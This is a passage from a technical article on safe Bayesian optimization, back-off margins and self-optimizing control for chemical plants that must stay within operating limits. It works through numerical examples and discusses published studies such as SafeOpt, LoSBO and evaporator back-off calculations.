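| 80 | 0.3 | 1.0 | −1.7 |

Far from the data, the prediction returns to the starting assumption and its full uncertainty. With more measurements, the two formulas become a system of linear equations that also accounts for measurement noise.

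The predictions for 55 and 65 tonnes an hour are identical. A chemical engineer might well expect less impurity at the lower rate, but the Gaussian process contains no process knowledge beyond its kernel and starting assumptions.

### Why ordinary Bayesian optimization crosses limits

Bayesian optimization fits a Gaussian process to measured profit and uses it to choose the next experiment. One simple rule picks the point with the highest optimistic estimate of profit, $\mu + \beta\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the predicted mean and standard deviation and $\beta$ is the weight on uncertainty. The plant runs there, the new measurement updates the model, and the cycle repeats. The method needs no gradients. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, write that tens of experiments may be enough, whereas deep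 reinforcement learning typically needs millions of interactions.

Suppose $\beta$ is 2 and the current operating point has a predicted profit of 1,000 dollars an hour with a standard deviation of 10. Its score is 1,020. An untried point with a prediction of 900 and a standard deviation of 100 scores 1,100, so the plant tries it first. The rule favours points where the prediction could be badly wrong, because a measurement there is informative. If the profit is poor, the plant loses some money for a few hours. But if the point lies beyond a limit, the plant has already violated the limit by the time anyone measures it. *ECCBO* (Krishnamoorthy, 2024) adds that the method chooses each point independently of the current one, so the set points can jump a long way.

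Constrained Bayesian optimization fits another Gaussian process to each limit and often multiplies a point's expected gain by the probability that the point is feasible. A point with an expected gain of 100 dollars and a 50% chance of being feasible then scores 50, which beats a point that is certain to be feasible and has an expected gain of 40. Only the final operating point has to meet the limits, whereas safe Bayesian optimization requires every experiment along the way to meet them too, with high probability (*A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development*, 2026).

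### One step of SafeOpt

Sui and colleagues introduced the best-known safe method, SafeOpt, in 2015. In a common variant, it works as follows:

1. Engineers supply at least one point that they know is safe, such as the present operating point.
2. The software calculates the pessimistic bound $\mu - \beta\sigma$ for the room at every candidate point. If the bound is zero or more, the point joins the safe set.
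3. Within the safe set, the software looks for two kinds of point. A possible maximizer is one whose optimistic profit is at least as high as the best pessimistic profit. An expander is one where a favourable measurement would add new points to the safe set.
4. The plant runs at the maximizer or expander with the widest gap between its optimistic and pessimistic bounds, and the measurements update the model.

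Suppose $\beta$ is 2 and, after a few measurements, the predicted room at each of two untried feed rates has a standard deviation of 0.5. The first has a predicted room of 1.2, so its bound is $1.2 - 2 \times 0.5 = 0.2$, and SafeOpt allows it. The second has a predicted room of 0.9, so its bound is −0.1, and SafeOpt excludes it even though the model predicts that it is safe. If a measurement at the first feed rate then lowers the standard deviation at the second to 0.4 and leaves the mean unchanged, the second's bound rises to 0.1 and SafeOpt allows it too.

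The same measurement may both widen the safe set and help find the most profitable point. Suppose the current point's profit lies between 990 and 1,010 dollars an hour and the newly admitted point's between 960 and 1,080. The new point could be the best, so it is a possible maximizer as well as an expander. A safe point with a profit between 860 and 940 cannot be the best and is worth trying only if it helps to widen the safe set. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) widens the safe set first and improves the objective afterwards.

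### What the guarantee assumes

With the right $\beta$, SafeOpt keeps every experiment in the whole run safe with probability at least $1-\delta$, where the user chooses $\delta$. A standard formula for step $t$ is

$$\beta_t = B + R\sqrt{2\left(\gamma_{t-1} + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)\right)}.$$

$R$ describes the size of the noise, whose distribution must not have heavy tails. $\gamma_{t-1}$ is the most information that the measurements so far could have given about the function. $B$ is an upper limit on the function's norm, a measure of complexity that is larger for functions that vary sharply relative to the kernel's length scale. The guarantee also requires a suitable kernel and a starting point that is actually safe. The original SafeOpt also requires a known limit on the function's slope.

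A margin of two standard deviations may not be enough for SafeOpt, whose bounds must hold at every candidate point and every step. A normal variable falls further than that below its mean only about 2% of the time, but this figure applies to a single point fixed in advance. SafeOpt's experiments also often lie at the edge of the safe set, where an error does the most harm.

The theoretical $\beta$ can be much larger than 2. If $B$ is 10, for instance, $\beta$ is at least 10. In the impurity example, the first measurement certifies feed rates up to 68.3 tonnes an hour with $\beta = 2$, but only up to 62.0 with $\beta = 10$.

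### The dispute over practical versions

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation they know of replaces the theoretical $\beta$ with a convenient constant, such as 2, 3 or 4, and so loses the guarantee. To test whether this matters, they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 random functions with a true norm of 10. The table's last column shows the best point found on a scale from 0% at the safety threshold to 100% at the function's maximum.

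| Method | Runs with a violation | The same, for the worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, $\beta = 2$ | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, $B = 2.5$ (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, $B = 10$ (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, $B = 20$ (too high) | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0 | 0 | 0.02% | 90.90% |

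Guessing too low a limit on the norm causes violations, and guessing too high often prevents the search from leaving its starting point. Even the correct value stopped 30% of the runs. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the mathematical characterizations of the norm and found none that an engineer could use to calculate this limit from ordinary process knowledge. A length scale four times too long also led to violations.

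LoSBO, in the last row, is their remedy. It uses the Gaussian process only to choose among safe points, and certifies those points in a simpler way. If a measurement shows a room of $y$, the noise is at most $E$ and the slope is at most $L$, then every point within a distance $d$ is safe as long as

$$y - E - L\,d \ge 0.$$

If the measured margin to the limit is 2, the noise is at most 0.1 and the slope is at most 0.2 per tonne an hour, the plant can move by up to 9.5 tonnes an hour and is certain not to cross the limit, however wrong the Gaussian process is.

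The slope is easier to interpret than the norm, but engineers still have to know an upper limit on it beforehand. In their simulations, Fiedler and colleagues calculated this limit from the true function and added 10%, which nobody can do for a plant. Stenger and colleagues suggest using a sensitivity analysis or a simulator, but the simulator may itself have model error. If a side reaction speeds up sharply above a certain temperature, the plant's slope could be much steeper than the simulator's, and LoSBO would then classify unsafe points as safe.

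The main defence of the constant $\beta$ is that it has worked. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge the successes users have reported, and Stenger and colleagues write that such heuristics may still give useful "cautious" behaviour. The two papers are hardly independent, because Menn and Trimpe co-wrote both. Stenger and colleagues also cite a hardware study that reported violations caused by wrong kernel settings. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, apply the same criticism to controller tuning, where a bad parameter can make the plant unstable.

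Whether caution is enough depends on what happens when the limit is crossed. A violation in 4% of runs may be tolerable if it means reprocessing a few tonnes of product, but not if it damages a reactor. In that case the plant needs an interlock whatever the optimizer does.

Krishnamoorthy relies on feedback controllers, rather than the Gaussian process, for safety. The controllers hold the constrained variables at set points, which Bayesian optimization chooses from the permitted range. For the Williams-Otto reactor, the by-product G may make up at most 8% of the outlet stream, so the optimizer may only choose set points between 7% and 8%. If the controllers reach their set points, the plant stays within its limits at steady state, even if the Gaussian process is badly wrong. But the scheme needs a continuous measurement of every constrained variable, and it doesn't rule out violations before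 the plant settles.

### Correcting a plant model with Gaussian processes

A company with an RTO system can keep its model and use a Gaussian process to learn the difference between the model and the plant. The learned correction can change the model's curvature, which the linear corrections of modifier adaptation cannot do. It also filters noise in data from past operating points and doesn't require separate experiments to measure gradients.

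del Rio Chanona, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020), in *Real-Time Optimization Meets Bayesian Optimization and Derivative-Free Optimization*, combined such corrections with a trust region and a rule that rewards exploration. They tested them on the Williams-Otto reactor with the same kind of wrong model that misled two-step RTO. In 30 simulations with different noise, the plant came close to its optimum within 7 to 11 iterations. It violated limits several times on the way, which is unsurprising because the method uses the corrected mean for each limit and keeps no margin. After a violation, the plant went back to its previous point.

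Their second test was a batch reactor in which cyanobacteria produce a pigment. The optimizer chose 12 inputs, which set the light and the nitrate feed during each batch. When the correction was added to an approximate model, all eight runs came close to the optimum within 25 to 40 iterations. Without the model, some runs came close after 20 iterations, but others were still far away after 50. Each iteration requires a 240-hour batch, so even with the model, 25 to 40 iterations in a single reactor would in practice take 250 to 400 days, plus 130 days for the 13 batches that supplied the initial data.

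Petsagkourakis, Chachuat and del Rio-Chanona (2021), in *Safe Real-Time Optimization using Multi-Fidelity Gaussian Processes*, added a margin of several standard deviations at each limit. To show why a margin alone is not enough, they fitted a Gaussian process to samples of $x\sin x$ and drew bands of up to ten standard deviations around its prediction. Away from the data the predictions were still poor, although by a standard inequality a band of ten standard deviations should contain the true value at least 99% of the time. The inequality holds only if the mean and standard deviation are right, and with few data both can be wrong. Their method therefore also keeps the trust region. According to the bioprocess paper, it converged faster and with fewer violations on a simulated photobioreactor than versions without the trust region or without a model.

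### Tuning controllers

Most experience with Bayesian optimization on real equipment comes from tuning controllers rather than choosing set points. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 hardware studies, of which 26 used laboratory demonstrators such as inverted pendulums and quadrotors. Others dealt with machine tools, wind farms and particle accelerators. The vast majority tuned fewer than ten parameters, and most used the basic method without constraints. These studies show that the method needs few experiments, but they are weak evidence about safety at a plant's limits.

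The bioprocess paper cites one process application, the tuning of an isotope separation, in which safe Bayesian optimization reduced violations by about 80% but did not eliminate them.

Recent work also tunes MPC parameters in this way, adjusting the controller's objective until the plant performs well even though the controller's model stays wrong. Nejatbakhsh Esfahani and Mohammadpour Velni (2025), in *Intersection of Reinforcement Learning and Bayesian Optimization for Intelligent Control*, argue that a model with better predictions does not necessarily lead to better control. They tune the MPC using measured performance and gradient estimates from reinforcement learning, but demonstrate the method only on a numerical example.

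### Drift and slow plants

Once SafeOpt has certified a point as safe, it treats that point as safe permanently. But if a plant's catalyst decays or its feed changes, even the starting point can become unsafe. In *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024) constructed an example in which this happens and SafeOpt still counts the starting point as safe.

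The proposed alternative, TVSafeOpt, gives older measurements less influence and reduces the estimated room at each point by an allowance for how much the limit may have moved. If the allowance is 0.05 per cycle, a point with a pessimistic estimate of room of 0.2 drops out of the safe set after the fourth cycle unless new measurements restore it. The algorithm stops if the safe set becomes empty.

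Li and colleagues compared the two methods on a simulated gas station, where three compressors share a changing load and the aim is to use as little power as possible. The sets of points that TVSafeOpt judged safe contained 73.9% fewer unsafe points than SafeOpt's. But they covered 40.0% less of the truly safe region, and TVSafeOpt's cumulative shortfall from the best achievable performance was 74.9% larger. Some of that difference arose because SafeOpt could also choose unsafe points.

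Drift is a bigger problem on slow plants. The runs of Fiedler and colleagues lasted 20 experiments, which would take 100 hours on a plant that needs five hours to settle. The feed may change several times in that time. If operators can measure what changes, such as feed composition or outdoor temperature, they can add it to the Gaussian process as another input, but the model then needs data for each combination of conditions.

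### Many inputs and separated safe regions

SafeOpt checks its bounds on a grid of candidate points. With 100 values per input, two inputs give 10,000 candidates, three give a million and five give ten billion. Fiedler and colleagues consider the grid impractical beyond about three inputs. They avoid it by searching directly within the regions that LoSBO certifies, and *Efficient sample selection for safe learning* (2022) replaces it with a series of optimization problems. Both approaches reduce the computation, but tuning more inputs still requires enough experiments on the plant to cover them.

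SafeOpt also cannot cross an unsafe gap. Suppose a compressor vibrates too much between 6,000 and 6,500 revolutions a minute but runs well on either side. A search that starts at 5,500 expands the safe set up to the edge of the gap and stops there, even if the most profitable speed is 7,000. SafeOpt's guarantee covers only the best point that the search can reach safely.

*GoSafe* (2021) extends SafeOpt to search for the global optimum, with a backup controller that can take over during a risky experiment. This works if the controller can detect trouble and return the system to safety before it crosses the limit, so the method would be little help with an impurity that the laboratory reports eight hours later.

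## How far should a plant stay back from its limits?

Safe Bayesian optimization recalculates its margin for every operating point it considers. A simpler method is to choose a margin in advance and optimize against a stricter limit. This margin, called back-off, is the distance engineers deliberately keep between the operating point and a limit to absorb disturbances and model error. With a back-off of $b$, the optimizer requires $g(u) + b \le 0$ instead of $g(u) \le 0$. Each unit of back-off costs the limit's shadow price, so engineers want the smallest back-off that keeps violations acceptably rare.

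### From steady state to closed loop

*Profitable and dynamically feasible operating point selection for constrained processes* (Nabil, Narasimhan and Skogestad, 2014) traces the idea to a method that Narraway, Perkins and Barton published in 1991 for comparing plant designs. It used the largest amplitude of a disturbance over a range of frequencies to find how far the plant had to stay from its limits. The method assumed perfect control of the measured variables and handled only one disturbance. Narraway and Perkins later extended it to realistic controllers.

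Later work allowed for several disturbances at once, at first only for a plant at steady state. Steady-state analysis misses some violations, because a plant can cross a limit while moving between two steady states that are both within it. Bahri, Bandoni and colleagues (1995) therefore used a dynamic model in *Back-off calculations in optimising control*. They calculated the profit lost to back-off without any control, then estimated how much of it different control schemes could recover. Figueroa and colleagues also optimized the controller settings, and Soliman and colleagues calculated the best back-off for a plant under MPC.

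### Three ways to choose the size

Suppose a product may contain at most 0.50% impurity. Disturbances make the impurity fluctuate around its average with a standard deviation of 0.04 percentage points, and the model's prediction of that average has an error with a standard deviation of 0.03 points. The fluctuations and the prediction error are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The shadow price of the impurity limit is $2,000 a day per 0.01 point.

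A worst-case calculation adds the largest disturbance and the largest model error that engineers think possible. If they take three standard deviations of each, the back-off is 0.12 + 0.09 = 0.21 points and costs 42,000 dollars a day. The plant then stays within the limit as long as both bounds hold, but most of the time this back-off is larger than needed, because the two extremes very rarely occur together.

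A chance constraint instead specifies how often the plant may violate the limit. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total standard deviation is 0.05 and the back-off is

$$b = z_p \sqrt{0.04^2 + 0.03^2} = 0.05\, z_p,$$

where $z_p$ is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability $p$. For 5% violations, $z_p$ is 1.645. The back-off is then 0.082, which puts the set point at about 0.418%.

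| Permitted violations | Back-off (points) | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | $0 |
| 10% | 0.064 | $12,800 |
| 5% | 0.082 | $16,450 |
| 1% | 0.116 | $23,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.155 | $30,900 |

As the first row shows, a plant that meets its limit only on average violates it half the time. *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020) gives the same reason for using back-offs when training control policies.

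The formula assumes normally distributed errors and a plant that responds linearly. In a nonlinear plant, the necessary back-off varies with the plant's state and is intractable to compute exactly, according to *A Constraint-Tightening Approach to Nonlinear Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2019). Engineers usually simulate the plant and its controllers instead, using many random combinations of parameters and disturbances, and count the violations. They then adjust the back-off and repeat the simulations, because the plant may respond differently at the new operating point. *Stochastic data-driven model predictive control using Gaussian processes* (2019) used 16 such rounds.

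In *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems*, Gracia, Krupa and colleagues (2025) connected a real industrial controller to a simulated reactor with a maximum temperature, a minimum product concentration and a minimum production rate. They defined 54 candidate controllers with different back-offs and other settings, and tested candidates on 1,156 simulated runs with random targets and feed temperatures. The share of runs with no violation was 96.9% without back-off and 99.5% with back-offs of 1.5 °C, 0.08 moles per litre and 20 moles an hour. In 1,000 new runs, the shares were 96.3% and 99.6%.

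The number 1,156 comes from a formula that allows for choosing among candidates:

$$N \ge \frac{1}{p}\left(r - 1 + L + \sqrt{2(r-1)L}\right), \qquad L = \ln\frac{MK}{\delta}.$$

With $N$ runs, the chance that a new run is worse than the $r$-th worst simulated run is at most $p$. This holds for all $M$ candidates and $K$ performance measures at once, except with probability $\delta$. Gracia and colleagues set $p$ to 3%, $r$ to 5, $K$ to 2 and $\delta$ to one in a million. A single candidate would have needed 977 runs. Allowing for the possibility that the best of 54 candidates was just lucky took only about 180 more. But the formula does not cover errors in the simulator, which are the same in every run.

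The scenario approach requires the optimizer to choose an operating point that satisfies the limits in every simulated case. The theory then bounds the chance that this point violates a limit in a new case (*Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, 2025). For a convex problem with $d$ inputs and $N$ sampled cases, that chance is at most $d/(N+1)$ on average, or 2% for two inputs and 99 cases. The bound already accounts for the optimizer's choice, but again it holds only if the real plant resembles the sampled ones.

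### How many violations are worth allowing?

If a violation costs money but causes no danger, the permitted rate is itself an economic choice. Suppose the cost is proportional to how far the plant exceeds the limit, at $c$ dollars per unit, and let $x$ be the random deviation from the set point. The total cost of a back-off $b$ is then

$$\mu b + c\,\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\, x - b)],$$

with $\mu$ again the shadow price. A slightly larger $b$ costs $\mu$ per unit at all times and saves $c$ per unit whenever the plant is over the limit, so the cost is lowest where

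$$P(x > b) = \frac{\mu}{c}.$$

In the impurity example, 5% is therefore the right rate of exceeding the limit if each 0.01 point over it costs 40,000 dollars a day, which is 20 times the shadow price.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty*, used a violation cost of this form in a simulation of continuous antibody production. At least 35% of the antibody had to carry a particular sugar structure, and the best operating point lay at that limit. Their total cost included violations and the loss from operating away from the optimum. An ordinary feedback controller had an average cost of 1.43. Adding software that altered the controller's output whenever it predicted a violation reduced this to 1.06 when no margin was used. A fairly large margin eliminated violations of the 35% limit but raised the cost to 1.28.

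Wang and colleagues then let the software learn the margin from operating data by estimating how cost changes with the margin. This reduced the average cost of violations by more than 60% compared with no constraint handling. The software also monitors that cost and relearns the margin if the cost changes. Because this learning requires some violations, it suits a product specification better than a limit that protects equipment.

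### What less variation is worth

In the impurity example, if better control halves the disturbance part from 0.04 to 0.02, the total standard deviation falls to 0.036. The back-off falls to 0.059, which saves about 4,600 dollars a day. Such savings are the usual economic case for better control, but they come only when someone moves the set point closer to the limit. At the old set point, a steadier plant violates the limit less often but doesn't gain this saving.

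Halving the model error instead would save about 2,400 dollars a day. The larger source of variation contributes most to the square root, so reducing it first usually saves more.

Nabil and colleagues calculated the effect of control for a simulated evaporator whose product had to reach a concentration of at least 35%. Feed and temperature disturbances had standard deviations of about 10% of their normal values, and they used a confidence level of 95%.

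| | Concentration set point | Profit per hour |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 35.00% | $693 |
| Disturbances, with feedback control | 35.26% | $635 |
| Disturbances, without control | 39.75% | −$415 |

The limit's shadow price was 229 dollars an hour per percentage point. Multiplying it by the two back-offs gives losses of 60 and 1,089 dollars an hour, close to the calculated 59 and 1,108. The 35.26% figure is optimistic for a real plant because the calculation assumes that the model has no error and that the controller knows the plant's complete state.

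A plant may also need a larger back-off when its controller has little spare capacity to correct disturbances. In another example from the same paper, a force holds a weight on a spring as close as possible to an upper position limit. Raising the maximum force from 15 to 18 newtons reduced the necessary back-off from 0.36 to 0.17 metres. Similarly, a plant that runs its cooling valve fully open cannot add cooling to correct a disturbance, so it may need to stay further below its temperature limit.

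### Why the optimizer needs a larger margin

An optimizer tends to pick points that the model makes look better than they are, an effect called the optimizer's curse. A margin based on the model's average error can therefore be too small at the chosen point. Suppose that in the impurity example the model underestimates impurity there by an average of 0.04 points, and the spread is still 0.05. The average impurity is then 0.458% instead of 0.418%, which leaves only 0.042 points to the limit, or 0.84 standard deviations. Violations rise from 5% to about 20%. Restoring the 5% rate would require a back-off of 0.122 points and cost another 8,000 dollars a day.

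The optimizer may also pick a point where the model is less certain. If the model error there has a standard deviation of 0.06 instead of 0.03, the original back-off allows violations 13% of the time, even without bias. *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) reports that, in a simulated batch process, a controller that ignored the uncertainty of its learned model often chose actions outside the range of its data, and significant violations followed.

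The adsorption simulations of Rebello and colleagues let us directly compare average error with error at the chosen point. The methane had to be at least 90% pure. After each disturbance, the researchers retrained the neural network on a few dozen new samples and optimized again with a back-off.

| Disturbance and retraining data | Average error on held-out samples | Back-off | Predicted purity | Actual purity |
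|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed change, samples at the new feed | 0.86 points | 2 points | 92.17% | 90.31% |
| Ageing adsorbent, samples at mixed ages | 0.57 points | 4.27 points | 95.35% | 88.56% |
| Ageing adsorbent, samples at the final age | 0.51 points | 2 points | 93.28% | 92.64% |

In all three cases the error at the chosen point was favourable and larger than the average error. After the feed change it was 1.86 points, more than twice the average, and used up nearly all the back-off. The 6.79-point error in the second row has a different main cause. The network had no input for the adsorbent's age, so it learned a compromise between younger and older material, and the held-out samples contained the same mix of ages.

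Selection does not always produce a favourable error. The original network, trained on about 6,000 samples before any disturbance, underpredicted purity by 0.10 to 0.85 points in all four optimizations where a purity limit was active. Seven cases are too few to measure the selection effect, but they show that a small average error does not guarantee a small error at the optimum.

### Steady bias and fluctuation

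The 5% in the impurity example combines two different things. Disturbances change from hour to hour, whereas a model error can stay the same for months. A company with one plant has one such error, and its violation rate depends on that error:

| Model's error in the average impurity | Share of time over the limit, with a back-off of 0.082 |
|---|---|
| 0.03 too high | 0.3% |
| None | 2% |
| 0.03 too low | 10% |
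| 0.06 too low | 29% |
| 0.10 too low | 67% |

If the impurity hardly fluctuated, a plant whose bias exceeded the back-off would violate the limit all the time. This happened in the study by Rebello and colleagues after the feed change. Until they retrained the network, its error was about 15 points and the back-off was only 2.

How much the fluctuation matters depends on what happens to the product. If a tank blends several days of production before sale, the hourly fluctuations largely cancel and the back-off has to cover only the bias. In the example, a back-off of 0.049 points would then be enough and would save about 6,600 dollars a day. If the limit is a temperature at which a reactor becomes dangerous, every excursion matters, so the back-off has to cover the fluctuation too.

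A steady bias is also easier to remove than to cover with a margin, if someone measures it. With a continuous analyser, feedback removes the bias, and the back-off only has to cover instrument error and the remaining fluctuation. If only the laboratory measures the impurity, engineers can average the results. Collecting 16 accurate samples, one every eight hours, takes about five days and gives the average with a standard error of 0.01 points, if the fluctuations between samples are independent. Correcting the model by the measured difference reduces the back-off to 0.068 and saves about 2,900 dollars a day. After a change of feed, the old samples may no longer describe the bias, so the plant needs the larger back-off until new results arrive.

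Steady-state back-off also does not account for the transition to a new operating point. In an optimization without disturbances, the adsorption unit studied by Rebello and colleagues ended at 92.2% purity, but purity first fell to 74% and stayed below the limit for three cycles. Preventing this requires slower moves or a dynamic controller.

### Several limits at once

A plant with three limits, each with a 5% violation rate, is within all of them 86% of the time if the errors are independent. To keep the combined rate at 5%, engineers can divide the permitted violations among the limits, as *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021) does when it splits a joint constraint into individual ones. An equal split allows each of the plant's three limits a 1.67% violation rate, which raises the impurity back-off from 0.082 to 0.106 and its cost from 16,450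 to about 21,300 dollars a day.

This division is safe however the errors are correlated, because the chance of at least one violation cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances. If the limits are violated together, the combined rate may be only 1.67%, and the back-off is then larger than necessary. Counting the simulation runs in which any limit is violated avoids this excess. The shares need not be equal, and it is cheaper to allow more violations at limits where back-off costs the most.

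### Margins that pile up

Several layers of control can each add a margin for the same uncertainty. If one team adds a back-off for disturbances and another adds one for model error, each sized for 5% violations, the total is $1.645 \times (0.04 + 0.03) = 0.115$ points. The combined calculation gave 0.082. The larger back-off costs about 6,600 dollars a day more and reduces violations to about 1%, below the intended 5%.

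Margins on capacity multiply when each group adds its own. Suppose the planners for the two-product plant assume 95% of the column's true capacity, the optimizer uses 95% of the planners' figure, and the operators stay 5% below that. The column then runs at 86% of its true capacity. At 200 dollars per tonne of capacity, the plant loses about 285 dollars an hour, whereas a single 5% margin would lose it 100 dollars an hour.

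A margin in one layer can also make the targets from another unreachable. In one run that Gracia and colleagues describe, the controller with back-offs settled away from its concentration target because the target lay outside the tightened limits, while the controller without back-offs reached the target but violated limits. An optimizer whose constraints don't include the lower layer's margin will keep sending such set points, and its predicted profit will include production that the controller prevents.

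Companies can avoid this by passing the true limits between layers and adding the back-off in only one of them. Someone must then be responsible for revising the back-off when the plant changes. Otherwise, a back-off chosen for an old analyser or a badly tuned controller can remain long after engineers have replaced the equipment.

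## Can ordinary feedback replace the online optimizer?

Back-off makes violations rarer, but an optimizer still picks the set points from a model. Self-optimizing control removes the model from daily operation. Engineers study the plant's optimum offline and choose a few measured variables for ordinary feedback controllers to hold constant. If they choose well, the plant stays near its optimum despite disturbances, without an online optimizer.

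Controllers first hold every active constraint at its limit, with back-off where necessary, which uses up one input per constraint. Engineers use any remaining inputs to hold variables whose best values hardly change with disturbances. Skogestad and Kaistha compare this to running, where a sprinter runs at maximum power, which is an active constraint, but a marathon runner has to hold something else constant. Heart rate works well because holding it constant adjusts the runner's pace for hills and wind without anyone measuring them.

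Their process example has two distillation columns in series that separate A, B and C, with B the most valuable. For a given feed, there are four quantities to choose. When energy is cheap, the purity limit on B and the maximum boilup of both columns are active, which leaves one quantity to choose. The A content at the top of the first column is a poor variable to hold constant because its best value changes with the feed rate. They instead hold the A content at the bottom of that column at 2.1%.

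### The ideal measurement can be the worst choice

The loss is the difference between the plant's cost (negative profit) and the lowest cost it could have had under the same disturbance $d$:

$$L = J(u, d) - J_{\text{opt}}(d).$$

In their 2017 survey *Self-Optimizing Control*, Jäschke, Cao and Kariwala call a set of variables self-optimizing if holding them constant gives an acceptable loss.

*Optimal Selection of Controlled Variables*, by Halvorsen, Skogestad and colleagues, gives the standard small example. The cost is $(u-d)^2$, where $u$ is the input and $d$ is the disturbance. The cost is zero at the best input, $u = d$, so the loss equals the cost. There are four candidate measurements, $y_1 = 0.1(u-d)$, $y_2 = 20u$, $y_3 = 10u - 5d$ and $u$ itself. The disturbance and the noise $n$ in each reading are independent, with mean zero and variance one. A controller adjusts $u$ until the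 chosen reading is zero, its best value when there is no disturbance.

If the controller holds $y_3$, then $10u - 5d + n = 0$, so $u = 0.5d - 0.1n$. The loss is $(0.5d + 0.1n)^2$, which averages $0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26$. The same calculation for the others gives:

| Variable held constant | Loss from the disturbance | Loss from noise | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1(u-d)$ | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| $20u$ | 1 | 0.0025 | 1.0025 |
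| $10u-5d$ | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| $u$ | 1 | 1 | 2 |

(Both papers present these numbers as worst-case losses, for disturbances and noise whose squares add up to at most one.)

The first measurement would be ideal if it could be read without error, because it is zero exactly when the plant is at its optimum, whatever the disturbance. But it changes by only 0.1 when the input $u$ changes by one, so a reading error of one makes the controller move $u$ by ten. With an instrument about 20 times more accurate, this measurement would become the best of the four.

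A good variable therefore needs a best value that disturbances hardly affect and a strong response to the input compared with its noise. Halvorsen and colleagues add that, if there are several variables, they should not be closely correlated. Profit itself is unsuitable because, as Jäschke and colleagues point out, it doesn't respond to the input at the optimum. If the profit set point is slightly too high, no input can reach it, and if it is slightly too low, two different inputs can.

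### Combining measurements

The null-space method combines several measurements into one variable whose best value doesn't change. Let $F$ list how much the best value of each measurement changes per unit of disturbance. In the example the best input is $u = d$, so for $y_1$, $y_2$, $y_3$ and $u$

$$F = (0,\; 20,\; 5,\; 1)^T.$$

A combination $c = Hy$ has a best value that changes by $HF$ per unit of disturbance. Engineers therefore choose $H$ so that

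$$HF = 0.$$

A constant set point for $c$ then stays optimal for every disturbance in the model, as long as the model is linear and the cost quadratic. The method needs at least as many independent measurements as inputs and disturbances combined.

One solution is $H = (0, 1, -4, 0)$, which gives $c = y_2 - 4y_3 = -20(u-d)$. Like the first measurement, $c$ depends only on $u-d$, but it responds 200 times as strongly. Its noise has a variance of $1 + 16 = 17$, so the expected loss is $17/400 = 0.0425$, compared with 100 for the first measurement.

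The condition $HF = 0$ alone doesn't guarantee a usable variable. $H = (0, 1, 0, -20)$ also satisfies it, but then $c = 20u - 20u$, which is always zero, so no controller can use it. The method also doesn't account for noise. Halvorsen and colleagues instead minimized the total loss and found a combination with a loss of 0.04055. With this combination, the disturbance causes a small loss, but noise has less effect.

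### Where the model still enters

Engineers use a model offline to find the active constraints, the set points and $F$. Once the controllers are running, they don't compare predicted profits, so they don't push the plant towards points where the model overestimates profit. But errors from the offline model remain in the design.

Suppose the true third measurement is $10u - 6d$. The null-space combination then leads to $u = 1.2d$ instead of $u = d$, and its expected loss rises from 0.0425 to 0.0825. Holding the third measurement alone would give an expected loss of 0.17, so the combination is still better. A wrong set point that shifts the input by 0.5 adds 0.25 to the expected loss for as long as it stays in place.

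A model does more damage when it identifies the wrong active constraints. If wrong margins led engineers to choose the wrong corner in the two-product plant, feedback would hold the plant there accurately, but profit would be 23% lower than at the best corner.

The optimizer's curse can also appear once, during design. With 30 measurements and four inputs to assign, engineers can choose from 27,405 sets of four measurements. The set with the lowest predicted loss will tend to do worse than predicted. Engineers can test that set on a more detailed simulator before installing it, but they can't test each new point this way when an optimizer picks one every few hours.

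Jäschke and colleagues acknowledge that there is no systematic way to deal with structural errors. If the model leaves out a disturbance that shifts the optimum, the controllers can hold every variable at its set point while the plant loses money, and the loss will not show in their readings.

### Switching between active constraints

When the active constraints change, the controllers have to switch. Selectors do this without a model. Several controllers each calculate a position for the same valve. A MIN-selector passes the smallest value to the valve, and a MAX-selector passes the largest.

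Skogestad describes a separator that splits the flow from a well into gas and liquid. A compressor holds the separator's pressure at 70 bar by removing gas. If the operator opens the feed valve too far, the compressor reaches full speed and the pressure rises. At 71 bar a second controller starts to close the feed valve, and a third closes it if the well pressure falls to 170 bar. A selector applies the smallest of the valve openings set by the operator and these two controllers, so production is as high as the equipment allows. When the bottleneck disappears, the selector switches back automatically.

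Constraints can also conflict. In Skogestad's simulation of a cow barn, the fan removes both carbon dioxide and heat. The controllers give up the less important limits first:

| Outdoors (°C) | Indoors (°C) | CO₂ (ppm) | Fan | Heater | What the controllers hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2 | 950 | 50% | off | preferred fan speed |
| −5 | 4.0 | 1,000 | 46% | 26% | CO₂ at 1,000, temperature at 4 °C |
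| −10 | 2.6 | 1,000 | 46% | 100% | CO₂ at 1,000 |
| −20 | 0.0 | 1,492 | 24% | 100% | temperature at 0 °C |
| −40 | −6.4 | 3,000 | 10% | 100% | CO₂ at 3,000 |

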